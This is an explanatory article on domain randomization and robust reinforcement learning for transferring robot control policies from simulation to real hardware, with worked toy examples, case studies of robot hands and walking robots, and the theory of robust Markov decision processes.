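# Domain randomization and robust reinforcement learning across many simulated environments

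## Training for a world that cannot be simulated exactly

Domain randomization trains a controller, usually for a robot, in many slightly different simulated worlds so that it will also work in the real one. Robust reinforcement learning has the same goal but judges the controller by how it performs in the worst world in a defined set. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more of a numerical reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers use both methods because they can train policies cheaply only in simulators, and no simulator reproduces a machine and its surroundings exactly.

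### Why policies learn in simulators

Trial and error on a real machine is slow and damages hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot built to withstand this kind of training. In 80-minute trials, a simple algorithm learned to make it walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second. A leg broke, and people occasionally had to free the robot from its own cables. The team also trained 2,304 policies in a simulation of the robot, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. Training them all on one physical robot would have taken more than three years.

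Simulation also runs in parallel. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card by simulating thousands of robots at once, and then ran policies on the real machines. Engineers call this step sim-to-real transfer, or "zero-shot" transfer if the policy gets no further training on the real system. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports zero-shot transfer for the company's own humanoid after a few hours of computing that simulated years of walking. Speed matters because, as Seo and colleagues describe it, engineers repeatedly train a policy, deploy it, discover a mismatch and correct the simulator.

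Training in simulation suits some tasks better than others. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering a nail. The floor stays put whatever the robot does, which makes it easy to simulate. A hammer shifts in the hand, and a simulator that gets the grip forces slightly wrong may teach a technique that works only in that simulator. The difference is one of degree, since walking also depends on contact forces, and simulated walkers have learned to exploit errors in how those forces are simulated.

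### How a high simulated score can mislead

Simulators leave out physical effects, use wrong values for quantities such as friction, and divide continuous time into steps. Training searches for high scores, so it favors behavior that exploits the resulting errors as readily as real skill, and such behavior can fail in reality. In early experiments with the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues obtained policies that earned high reward by jittering the feet very fast, which made the simulated robot slide forward but not the real one. They had to adjust the simulator's contact model until rapid shaking no longer moved the simulated body.

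*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a robotic fish, offers a general explanation for such cases. A low-fidelity simulator is valid only over a bounded region of motions, the policy has no information about where that region ends, and "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The paper presents this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof, because the team never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, traces this concern to Rodney Brooks, who warned in 1992 of overfitting to effects that exist only in simulation. In 2010 Koos and colleagues conjectured that the best solutions in simulation often rely on the phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

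Simulation can also rank policies in the wrong order, which can do as much harm as a more dramatic failure. Lupu and colleagues tested a sample of policies on the real robot, with simulated speeds ranging from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All of them walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. An engineer who chose by simulated score would have picked the wrong policy without seeing any sign of a problem.

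### The reality gap and the performance gap

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. Uncertainty about the world enters through the transition probabilities: on a slicker floor the same motor command has different consequences. A policy π collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is the expected discounted sum

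R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where P stands for the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the classical result for a known P: some policy that looks only at the current state, and never randomizes, does as well as any policy with memory. For an unknown P this is no longer true.

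*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is how far the simulated transition probabilities and sensor readings diverge from the real ones, averaged over the situations that arise in reality. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a given policy's scores in simulation and in reality, |R(π, P_sim) − R(π, P_real)|. Engineers cannot remove the reality gap entirely, but Aljalbout and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because a policy that is insensitive to the remaining differences will still transfer.

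Narrowing the reality gap does not guarantee a better policy either. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot by predicting its movements. A separate physics model stood in for the real robot. Policies trained in the published network walked in that physics model. Singh then trained 18 copies of the network further on data from the physics model, and all 18 predicted it better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. The study covered one robot with one gait on flat ground and used no hardware, but it shows that a simulator can predict more accurately and still be worse for training policies.

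The performance gap is a poor target on its own, because the engineer wants a high return in the real world. A robot that stands still has a gap of zero, since it earns the same low score in simulation as in reality.

### Two worlds and five policies

A toy problem adapted from Grand-Clément shows what we might want from a policy when the world is uncertain. From a start state, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives 0. Both states then lead back to the start. The first action leads to the good state in world A, and the second does in world B. The world never changes, but the agent doesn't know at the outset which one it is in.

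With a discount of 0.9, an agent that always chooses correctly collects rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. The policy "always take the first action" earns this in world A and nothing in world B. It is a specialist policy, which means it is trained for a particular world or a narrow range around it. A broad policy is a single policy trained to work across a wide range of worlds. The simplest one here has no memory and flips a fair coin at every visit to the start, which earns an average of 2.37 in each world.

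An agent with memory can flip the coin once and observe which state it reaches. It then repeats the same action forever if the state is good, or switches to the other action forever if it is bad. The first round contributes 0.45 on average and the later rounds 3.84, for a total of 4.29 in both worlds. This policy is adaptive, meaning that it can infer from recent experience which world it is in. A variant starts with the first action instead of flipping a coin, then uses the result in the same way.

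The table gives each policy's return and largest regret. A policy's regret in a given world is how far its return falls short of the best policy's return in that world.

| Policy | World A | World B | Average, even odds | Average, 90% on A | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 4.74 | 0 | 2.37 | 4.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 4.74 | 2.37 | 0.47 | 0 | 4.74 |
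| Coin-flip at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Flip once, then remember | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0.45 |
| First action, then remember | 4.74 | 3.84 | 4.29 | 4.65 | 3.84 | 0.90 |

A policy without memory that takes the first action with probability x earns 4.74x in world A and 4.74(1 − x) in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, its average is 2.37 for every x, so a reckless bet and a cautious mixture have the same average. The worst case is 4.74 times the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is highest only when x = 0.5. If world A instead has a probability of 90 per cent, the average becomes 4.74(0.1 + 0.8x), which is highest when the policy always bets on A. The worst case does not depend on these probabilities, so x = 0.5 still gives the best protection. The choice between the two criteria depends on how bad a zero in world B would be and how much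 the 90 per cent figure can be trusted.

Memory narrows this disagreement to the opening move. Starting with the first action gives the higher average reward, while flipping the coin gives the better worst case. An agent that flips once and remembers the result earns slightly more than one that bets outright on A, even when the odds favour A by nine to one. However, memory is unusually effective in this toy example because a single observation settles which world the agent is in, and a mistake loses only one reward. If the right action led to the good state only 60 per cent of the time, the agent would need many rounds to be sure, and a real robot that explores with the wrong action may fall over.

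Minimizing the largest regret and maximizing the worst-case return select the same policy in this example only because perfect play earns the same in both worlds. If the good state paid 0.2 in world B instead of 1, the policy without memory that has the best worst-case return (0.79) would take the first action one time in six. The one with the smallest maximum regret (also 0.79) would take it five times in six. Worst-case return gives most weight to world B, where even perfect play earns little, whereas regret gives most weight to the other world, where there is more to lose.

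The same toy example shows why simulated scores run high even without a faulty contact model. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect simulation optimization bias. When a search picks the policy with the highest average return over n randomly drawn training worlds, the expected value of that return is never below the best average any policy can achieve over the whole distribution. It is usually higher, because the search fits the policy to the particular worlds drawn. With memoryless policies and even odds, training on a single drawn world produces a specialist with a simulated score of 4.74, although no memoryless policy averages more than 2.37 over the distribution. With two draws, both worlds are the same half the time, so the simulated score averages 3.55 and the excess falls from 2.37 to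 1.18.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias shrinks as the number of training worlds grows, assuming the real world comes from the same distribution as those worlds. The Open Ant's feet jittered because of an error in the contact model, and adding more worlds with the same contact model would not have corrected the error.

### Four answers and three disputes

Researchers have taken four approaches to this problem. Domain randomization, in its basic form, draws the simulator's parameters at random and maximises mean return over the draws. Robust methods fix a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and maximise the return under its worst member. Adaptive methods give the policy a memory and train it to identify which environment it is in as it acts. System identification involves measuring the real system, estimating its parameters, and training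 on a narrow range around the estimate.

In the toy example, measuring means finding out in advance which world it is and then deploying the specialist for that world. This earns 4.74 if the measurement is right and nothing if it is wrong, so on average it beats flipping once and remembering only if the measurement is right more than about 90 per cent of the time. An agent can also combine the approaches by starting with the action the measurement recommends and switching if it lands in the bad state.

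Advocates of the four approaches disagree on three questions. The first is how much return broad training loses compared with a specialist that happens to fit the real world. In the toy example, the coin-flip policy loses 2.37 and the policy that flips once and remembers loses 0.45, but nothing guarantees losses this small for a real robot. The second is whether training for the average or for the worst case protects better in practice, where nobody knows the odds and somebody has to choose the uncertainty set. The third is what happens when reality lies outside the simulated range. If the toy example had a third world where the right action alternated from one visit to the next, the policy that flips once and remembers would stop checking after its first visit, and its return would drop from 4.29 to 2.17, below the 2.37 that the plain coin-flip would still earn.

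## Randomizing the simulator and training for the average

Engineers who randomize a simulator's settings over wide ranges accept that they will never match a real machine exactly, and argue that they don't have to. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hypothesize that if the simulated worlds differ enough, a trained network will treat reality as one more variation. A policy that has to work under many frictions, masses and motor delays cannot depend on the quirks of one setting. The engineer needs to know roughly how inaccurate the simulator may be, but doesn't need the exact values.

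### The objective and the training loop

Let ξ stand for the simulator settings that an engineer randomizes, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let P_ξ be the transition probabilities that follow from them. The engineer chooses a probability distribution ν over these settings, called the randomization range. Training then searches for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, P_ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν,

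which is the expected return in a world drawn at random from the range. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, write the objective in this form and point out that the policy does not receive ξ as an input. One policy has to serve every world in the range.

For a fixed range, the gradient of J (the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the average) equals the average of the gradients in the individual worlds. One episode in one random world therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient, and a batch of thousands gives a good one, without computing the expectation exactly. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the engineer only changes what the simulator does when it resets. Training for the worst world is harder to set up because it requires finding that world first.

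A high average also limits how often a policy can do badly. Regret is never negative, so if a policy's average regret over the range is 1, its regret can reach 10 or more in at most a tenth of the worlds, weighted by their probability. If reality resembles a typical draw, the policy will probably do well. But a high average doesn't guarantee good performance in any single world, and the policy may fail badly in a part of the range that training rarely samples.

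At the company OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, applied the method to a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. They began by choosing what to vary and by how much. After calibrating the simulator against the real hand, they multiplied its physical parameters by random factors:

| Parameter | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
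|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the hand's parts | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 | 1.5 |

They also varied gravity and the joint limits, and added effects the simulator lacked, including delayed commands, slack in the motors, small random pushes on the block and position marker readings that briefly froze.

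At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new physical parameters and kept them fixed until the episode ended. Episodes ran in parallel on 384 computers, each with 16 processor cores, and produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Another machine with eight graphics cards used all this experience to update a single policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

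A second network estimated the expected return. Because it was used only during training, Andrychowicz and colleagues could give it exact joint angles and velocities from the simulator, which the policy never received. They also withheld readings from the hand's built-in touch sensors from the policy because they could not simulate them convincingly. After training, they ran the policy on the physical hand without changing its weights.

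### From evolved controllers to images and dynamics

Roboticists used the idea before deep learning. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to Jakobi, who worked in evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed controllers in simulation by selection and mutation. In 1997 Jakobi proposed the "Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis", which recommends completely randomizing every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing all the others. Controllers can't evolve to rely on an artefact that changes from trial to trial, so even a crude, minimal simulation may be enough.

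Later work on images follows the first half of Jakobi's rule. According to Tobin and colleagues, Sadeghi and Levine trained a policy in 2016 to steer a small quadrotor from camera images. They varied the simulated scenes and used about 200 surface textures, most of them realistic. The policy then flew a real quadrotor through hallways and open spaces. But avoiding walls doesn't take much precision, and Tobin and colleagues wanted to know whether randomization could support a more precise task and whether the textures had to look real at all.

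"Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World" describes a neural network trained to locate an object on a table from one camera image. It used supervised learning on labelled simulated images, not reinforcement learning. Every surface received a random flat color, a gradient or a checker pattern. The number and position of the lights varied, the camera moved within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, and up to ten irrelevant objects cluttered the table. The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

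The network transferred well only if training included certain kinds of variety. Accuracy fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving clutter out of training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Random pixel noise made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator's dynamics rather than its appearance while a policy learned to push an object to a target with a robot arm. The policy performed similarly on the real arm, even when the simulator's calibration was substantially wrong. Physical parameters have a basis in reality, so the second half of Jakobi's rule limits how much they can be varied. A network can ignore an absurd wall color, but the right way to push a box depends on its friction, so each extra world may require different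 behavior.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In the hand project, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested how much of the transfer came from randomization. They trained one policy with all the variations and four others with either one group or all of them removed. They gave each policy ten trials on the same hand, interleaving the trials in case the hardware changed. They scored each trial by the number of consecutive successful rotations and ended it when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation or completed 50 rotations.

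| Training worlds | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Without varied physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without the added unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without any randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

Trials with the fully randomized policy ranged from 1 to 50 rotations, so the gap between the first two rows means little. The gap between the first and last rows is harder to dismiss, because without randomization six of the ten trials achieved no rotations and the best achieved 6.

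Randomization increased the training needed to reach the same performance at rotating the block from about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) to about 100 years (50 hours). A large reality gap also remained, since the policy managed a median of 13 rotations on the robot but 50 in simulation.

Memory also seemed to help. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can adjust to its current environment. A version without memory reached a median of only 3.5 rotations on the robot, although the team tested the two at different times. In the simulator without randomization, both kinds of network learned equally well.

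### Widening the ranges automatically

In OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the same type of hand had to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The team relied on a new method, automatic domain randomization, to cover the differences between the simulated cube's dynamics and a real cube's, rather than trying to match them closely.

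The method gives each parameter a lower and an upper bound, and both start at the calibrated value, so training begins in a single simulated environment. From time to time the algorithm picks one bound to test. If the cube's width currently ranges from 5.5 to 5.9 centimetres, for example, a test of the upper bound sets the width to 5.9 and draws all other parameters at random. After enough test episodes, the algorithm averages the number of successful moves. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the upper bound outward by a fixed step; if the average is below a low threshold, it moves the bound back in. It adjusts every other bound in the same way, using that bound's own tests.

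By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Gravity varies far less than this on Earth, but Akkaya and colleagues wanted the wide range because they conjectured that a network with memory will learn to work out the dynamics as it acts if the simulated worlds are too varied for it to memorise a solution for each.

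The cleanest comparison was on the older block task, where a perfect score is again 50. Each policy had ten trials on the robot.

| Ranges | Training time | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand in 2018 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early snapshot | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle snapshot | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late snapshot | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
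| Automatic, longest run | Longer, with more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The later snapshots had more training as well as wider ranges, so they do not isolate the effect of width. The first and fourth rows allow a fair comparison because the two policies had the same network, settings and training time, and differed only in the simulated environments they trained in. Akkaya and colleagues measure width by entropy, which for these ranges is the average logarithm of the distance between the bounds. By this measure, the geometric mean width of the automatic ranges was at least 1.6 times that of the hand-set ones. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but the one trained on wider ranges managed five times as many rotations on the robot.

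For the cube, the team used a random scramble of 26 face rotations, plus 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 steps. The hand applied the scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as undoing it. A policy trained with hand-set randomization ranges completed 1.8 steps on average, and one trained for the same amount with automatic ranges completed 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8 steps. It got at least halfway in six of ten trials and completed all 43 steps in two. That policy trained for several months and gathered most of the project's roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

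The two complete solutions relied on a cube with electronic sensors that reported its face angles. With cameras alone, the same policy averaged 12.8 steps and never solved the cube. The vision network also needed randomization. When trained without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

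### What the network's memory had learned

Akkaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy adapted to its simulated environment, as they had conjectured. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. Flips became faster over a trial, settling at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the team erased the network's memory partway through a trial, flips slowed abruptly and then sped up again. The same happened when they changed the physical parameters mid-trial, but the hand also dropped the cube more often, as expected if the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old parameters.

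The slowdown after the erasure was smaller than the one at the start of a trial. By then the cube lay in a more convenient position in the hand, so some of the initial improvement comes from a better grip rather than memory. When the team disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then declined, but performance never returned to the level of an intact hand.

In a second test, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's internal state whether a given parameter was above or below its average. The predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode. Within seconds they were right more than 80 per cent of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60 per cent for its mass. This difference fits the task, because size affects every grip while mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. Nobody had trained the policy to estimate either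 quantity. The section on adaptive policies explains why average-case training rewards this kind of memory.

### Widening as far as success allows

Automatic domain randomization uses its test episodes inefficiently, because each one informs only a single bound. It also spends much of its training at the edges of the range, about half in OpenAI's version by the account of Tiboni and colleagues. Their method, called DORAEMON, adjusts the whole distribution at once. It looks for the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

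maximise H(ν) subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α.

Here H(ν) is the entropy of ν, G(π, ν) is the probability that an episode succeeds when worlds are drawn from ν, and α is a success rate the engineer chooses. The engineer also has to define success, for instance as bringing a box within 3 centimetres of a target.

Training alternates between improving the policy and reshaping ν. To judge a candidate distribution without running new episodes, the algorithm reuses the K episodes it already has and reweights them:

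estimated G = (1/K) Σ [ν_new(ξ_k) / ν_old(ξ_k)] × (1 if episode k succeeded, otherwise 0).

The algorithm gives an episode more weight if its simulated environment would be more common under the candidate distribution. The resulting estimates of success become unreliable when the candidate differs greatly from the distribution that generated the episodes, so the algorithm limits the size of each change. If the success rate falls below α, the algorithm moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success before trying to widen the distribution again.

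Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that has to hold its position on a slope of unknown angle. Beyond a certain angle, the cart's motor is too weak for any policy to succeed. If the policy had to succeed on every slope, the range would have to stay below that angle, and in most real tasks nobody knows the equivalent limit. With α below 1, the range can extend past the limit until the impossible slopes account for all the permitted failures. Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments. They note that a success rate, unlike an average return, does not depend on how bad the failures are.

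The researchers tested DORAEMON on a robot arm pushing a box with an unknown center of mass, randomizing 17 parameters in training. Each approach had 30 attempts on the real arm. DORAEMON's policies succeeded in 18, those from the researchers' version of automatic domain randomization in 8, and those trained without randomization in 4. Policies trained on the full range from the start never succeeded, consistent with their 0.02 per cent success rate in simulation. A rival method that also adjusts its range succeeded 14 times, close enough to 18 that chance could explain the difference.

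All ten policies trained on the full range failed to learn any useful behavior. This shows that the range was too hard to start training on, not that a broad policy is impossible. Akkaya and colleagues saw a milder version of this with the block. Policies that started on wide fixed ranges learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew, and learning took longer as the fixed range got wider.

### Practice and evidence from 2025 and 2026

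Walking robots are now routinely trained this way. Figure simulated thousands of copies of its humanoid at once, each with different physical parameters, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. One network then ran on ten physical robots without adjustment. Manufacturers have a particular reason to want a policy that tolerates such variation, because no two robots leave the factory identical and tuning a policy for each would be costly. Figure also used a fast feedback loop on the robot that measures joint torque and corrects for errors in the simulated motors. The company published no success rates.

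Manipulation has better data. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms to find out which kinds of variation help. Their policies were vision-language-action models, large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In the main experiment the networks learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with one factor varied at a time. Averaging the published results over the five tasks gives these success rates:

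| What varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance. Different wallpaper doesn't change the correct movement, but a higher table requires a different reach, so the network has to connect what the camera shows with where the arm should go. Jin and colleagues also found that changing the background or camera position at every frame worked better than changing it once per episode.

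Jin and colleagues started with a policy trained by imitation, which succeeded in 5.6 per cent of real trials. Further training with reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised the success rate to 33.4 per cent. Randomizing the simulator during this stage raised it to 42.8 per cent. Randomization helped on all five tasks but accounted for the smaller part of the total gain. Even with it, success at hitting a block with a hammer was only 16 per cent.

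Wider ranges did not help in a smaller experiment by Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. The controller had to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from a motorised cart, a system called a cart-pole. A balancing policy trained in an accurate simulator without randomization worked on the hardware straight away. Their first swing-up policy switched the motor so violently that it broke a wheel in under two seconds.

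Xu and Tran then smoothed the motor commands and tried several ranges, widening them gradually in some runs. The only policy that worked on the hardware came from varying three motor parameters by up to 5 per cent. Policies failed if they were trained with no variation, with four parameters varied by 10 per cent, or with all the physical parameters varied by 10 per cent. Several of the failed policies had reached the upright position in every simulated test with moderate noise.

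The result fits Jakobi's advice to vary real quantities only slightly, but it is weak evidence for any particular width because the successful case differed from the others in both the number of parameters and the size of the variation. Xu and Tran could not rerun it without the gradual widening, and they describe their tests as a limited campaign.

A broader comparison, though only in simulation, also found no steady benefit from wider randomization. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 control tasks with five levels of randomization. SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, while TD-MPC2 learns a model of the world and plans with it. The narrowest randomized level multiplied masses by 0.85 to 1.15, and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8. Randomization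 could help all three algorithms, and none had a consistent advantage.

PPO often produced a good policy in the least time, even though it generally needed more simulated experience. It ran 2,048 simulations in parallel, while the other two algorithms ran one each, their standard setup, so the comparison partly reflects how engineers usually run each algorithm. Hamed and colleagues name the work of Seo and colleagues, who trained humanoids in fifteen minutes, as a starting point for a parallel version of SAC.

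Jin and colleagues say that for reality to be one more variation, every observation that can occur in it should have some probability of occurring in training. Hamed and colleagues tested policies in worlds that only the two widest training ranges fully covered, and those ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones. In a task where a finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well although the test worlds lay outside it. Covering the real world is therefore not enough, because each added world makes learning harder and leaves less practice in the others. The comparison used the best of several training runs for each setting, which may hide how often training failed.

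### Are the ranges just trial and error?

If engineers adjust the ranges until the robot works, critics can fairly question the term "zero-shot". The policy has never trained on real data, but the engineers have used results from the real robot to choose the ranges. Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI write that the lab's 2018 results took months of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the robot. When they ran the 2018 policy again on the 2019 setup, its mean fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because the hardware had changed and the hand-set ranges no longer suited it.

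Defenders reply that an algorithm can now do the tuning. In the block experiment, a late snapshot of the policy trained with automatic randomization reached 13.3 rotations on the altered hardware, though nobody had adjusted its ranges to the robot. A new policy trained with the old hand-set ranges reached 2.7. Wide ranges also make the exact bounds less important, since moderate wear or a repair is less likely to take the robot outside them.

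This answers only part of the objection. Automatic methods widen a parameter's range wherever the policy can still succeed, which may not be where the simulator is wrong. If a parameter hardly affects the task, its range can grow very wide and raise the entropy without making the policy more useful. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that engineers who know something about the real dynamics may do better to keep the distribution near the values they know. People still choose the thresholds, the starting point and the definition of success, and Akkaya and colleagues kept improving the simulator throughout the months of training.

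Above all, someone has to choose which parameters to randomize. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried their method on a sphere and never got more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not varied any parameter that governs rolling. An automatic method would not have added the missing parameter. Akkaya and colleagues, working with a cube, tried to cover such omissions by using randomly generated networks to disturb the simulation. This adds variety without anyone having to identify a physical cause, but the disturbances may not resemble those the real hand encounters.

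## Training for the worst world in a defined set

An average over many simulated worlds can hide very poor performance in a few of them. Suppose a bold policy earns 100 in 99 out of 100 worlds and loses 1,000 in the other, while a cautious policy earns 85 in all of them. The bold policy has the higher average, 89 against 85, so domain randomization would select it. But a robot operates in only one world, and if that is the bad one, the robot may fail every time it runs.

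The comparison also depends on the probability of the bad world, which may be unknown. The bold policy has the better average only if that probability is below about 1.4 per cent, and an engineer who set the randomization range by judgement is unlikely to know it that precisely. Robust methods do not need the probability, and here they select the cautious policy whatever its value.

### A guarantee in place of an average

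A robust MDP is an MDP with an uncertainty set U in place of a single P. The goal is to find the policy π that solves

maximise over π: min R(π, P), with P in U.

Training for the worst world is like playing against an adversary. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the world in U where that policy earns the least reward.

This objective is attractive because it offers a guarantee, which Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. Suppose engineers construct U from measurements, using a procedure that captures the true transition probabilities 95 per cent of the time. When U contains those probabilities, the real return is at least as high as the worst-case return over U. When it doesn't, the real return may be lower. The worst-case return is therefore a lower bound on the real return with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and engineers don't have to specify which worlds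 inside U are likely.

According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the subject its modern form in 2005, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem analysed a broader class of uncertainty sets in 2013. Recent papers often call the subject "distributionally robust reinforcement learning" because the adversary chooses a probability distribution over next states.

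### Why the general problem is hard

With an arbitrary uncertainty set, the agent may need memory. In the two-world example, remembering one outcome raised the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 4.29. In other problems, the agent may need to remember the entire history, which is impractical to store.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent might start. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to two one-step decisions governed by the same unknown probability p. In state X, the agent's best action earns 1 − p on average. In state Y, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that yields 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. An agent that always starts in Y should refuse the gamble, because p might be 0. But if it starts in X or Y with equal probability, it should gamble half the time in Y. A lower p then reduces its return in Y and raises its return in X by the same amount, so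 its average return is 0.25 whatever p is, whereas always refusing would guarantee only 0.

Even computing a given policy's worst-case return can be intractable. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads. The agent makes no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. These probabilities must add up to 1 across the roads leaving each town, and also across the roads entering it. To minimize the return, the adversary must keep the agent away from home for as long as possible.

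Under this rule the average trip home takes at most n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is 2.44 for five towns and a discount factor of 0.9. The adversary can reach that minimum only if the map contains a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore also show whether such a round trip exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the map grows.

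In both examples, the difficulty comes from links between states. An agent can choose its action in each state independently, but the adversary cannot choose separately for each state if the same p applies to two decisions or if the roads entering a town must balance.

### Letting the adversary choose state by state

Rectangularity removes those links. An uncertainty set is rectangular by state if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. It is rectangular by state and action if the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state. The name refers to the way a rectangle contains every combination of its allowed horizontal and vertical positions.

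The kind of rectangularity affects which policies are optimal. If the set is rectangular by state and action, the adversary can in effect respond to the action the agent has taken, so the agent gains nothing by randomizing, and some deterministic policy without memory is optimal. If the set is rectangular only by state, the adversary must choose the consequences of all the actions together, before the agent draws one at random, and the agent may do better by mixing actions. Some policy without memory is still optimal if the set is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. Memory helped in the two-world set because that set doesn't include mixtures of the two worlds.

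The adversary is considerably stronger if it can choose separately for each action. In the two-world example, it could make both actions lead to the bad state, so no policy could guarantee more than 0.

Rectangularity makes the worst case computable because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. In each state, the adversary's action is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Methods for finding the best policy in a known MDP can therefore find the worst world for the agent's policy.

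Let v(s) be the highest return that the agent can guarantee from state s, and let U(s, a) be the set of allowed distributions over next states after action a. For sets rectangular by state and action, v satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s, a) of Σ q(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

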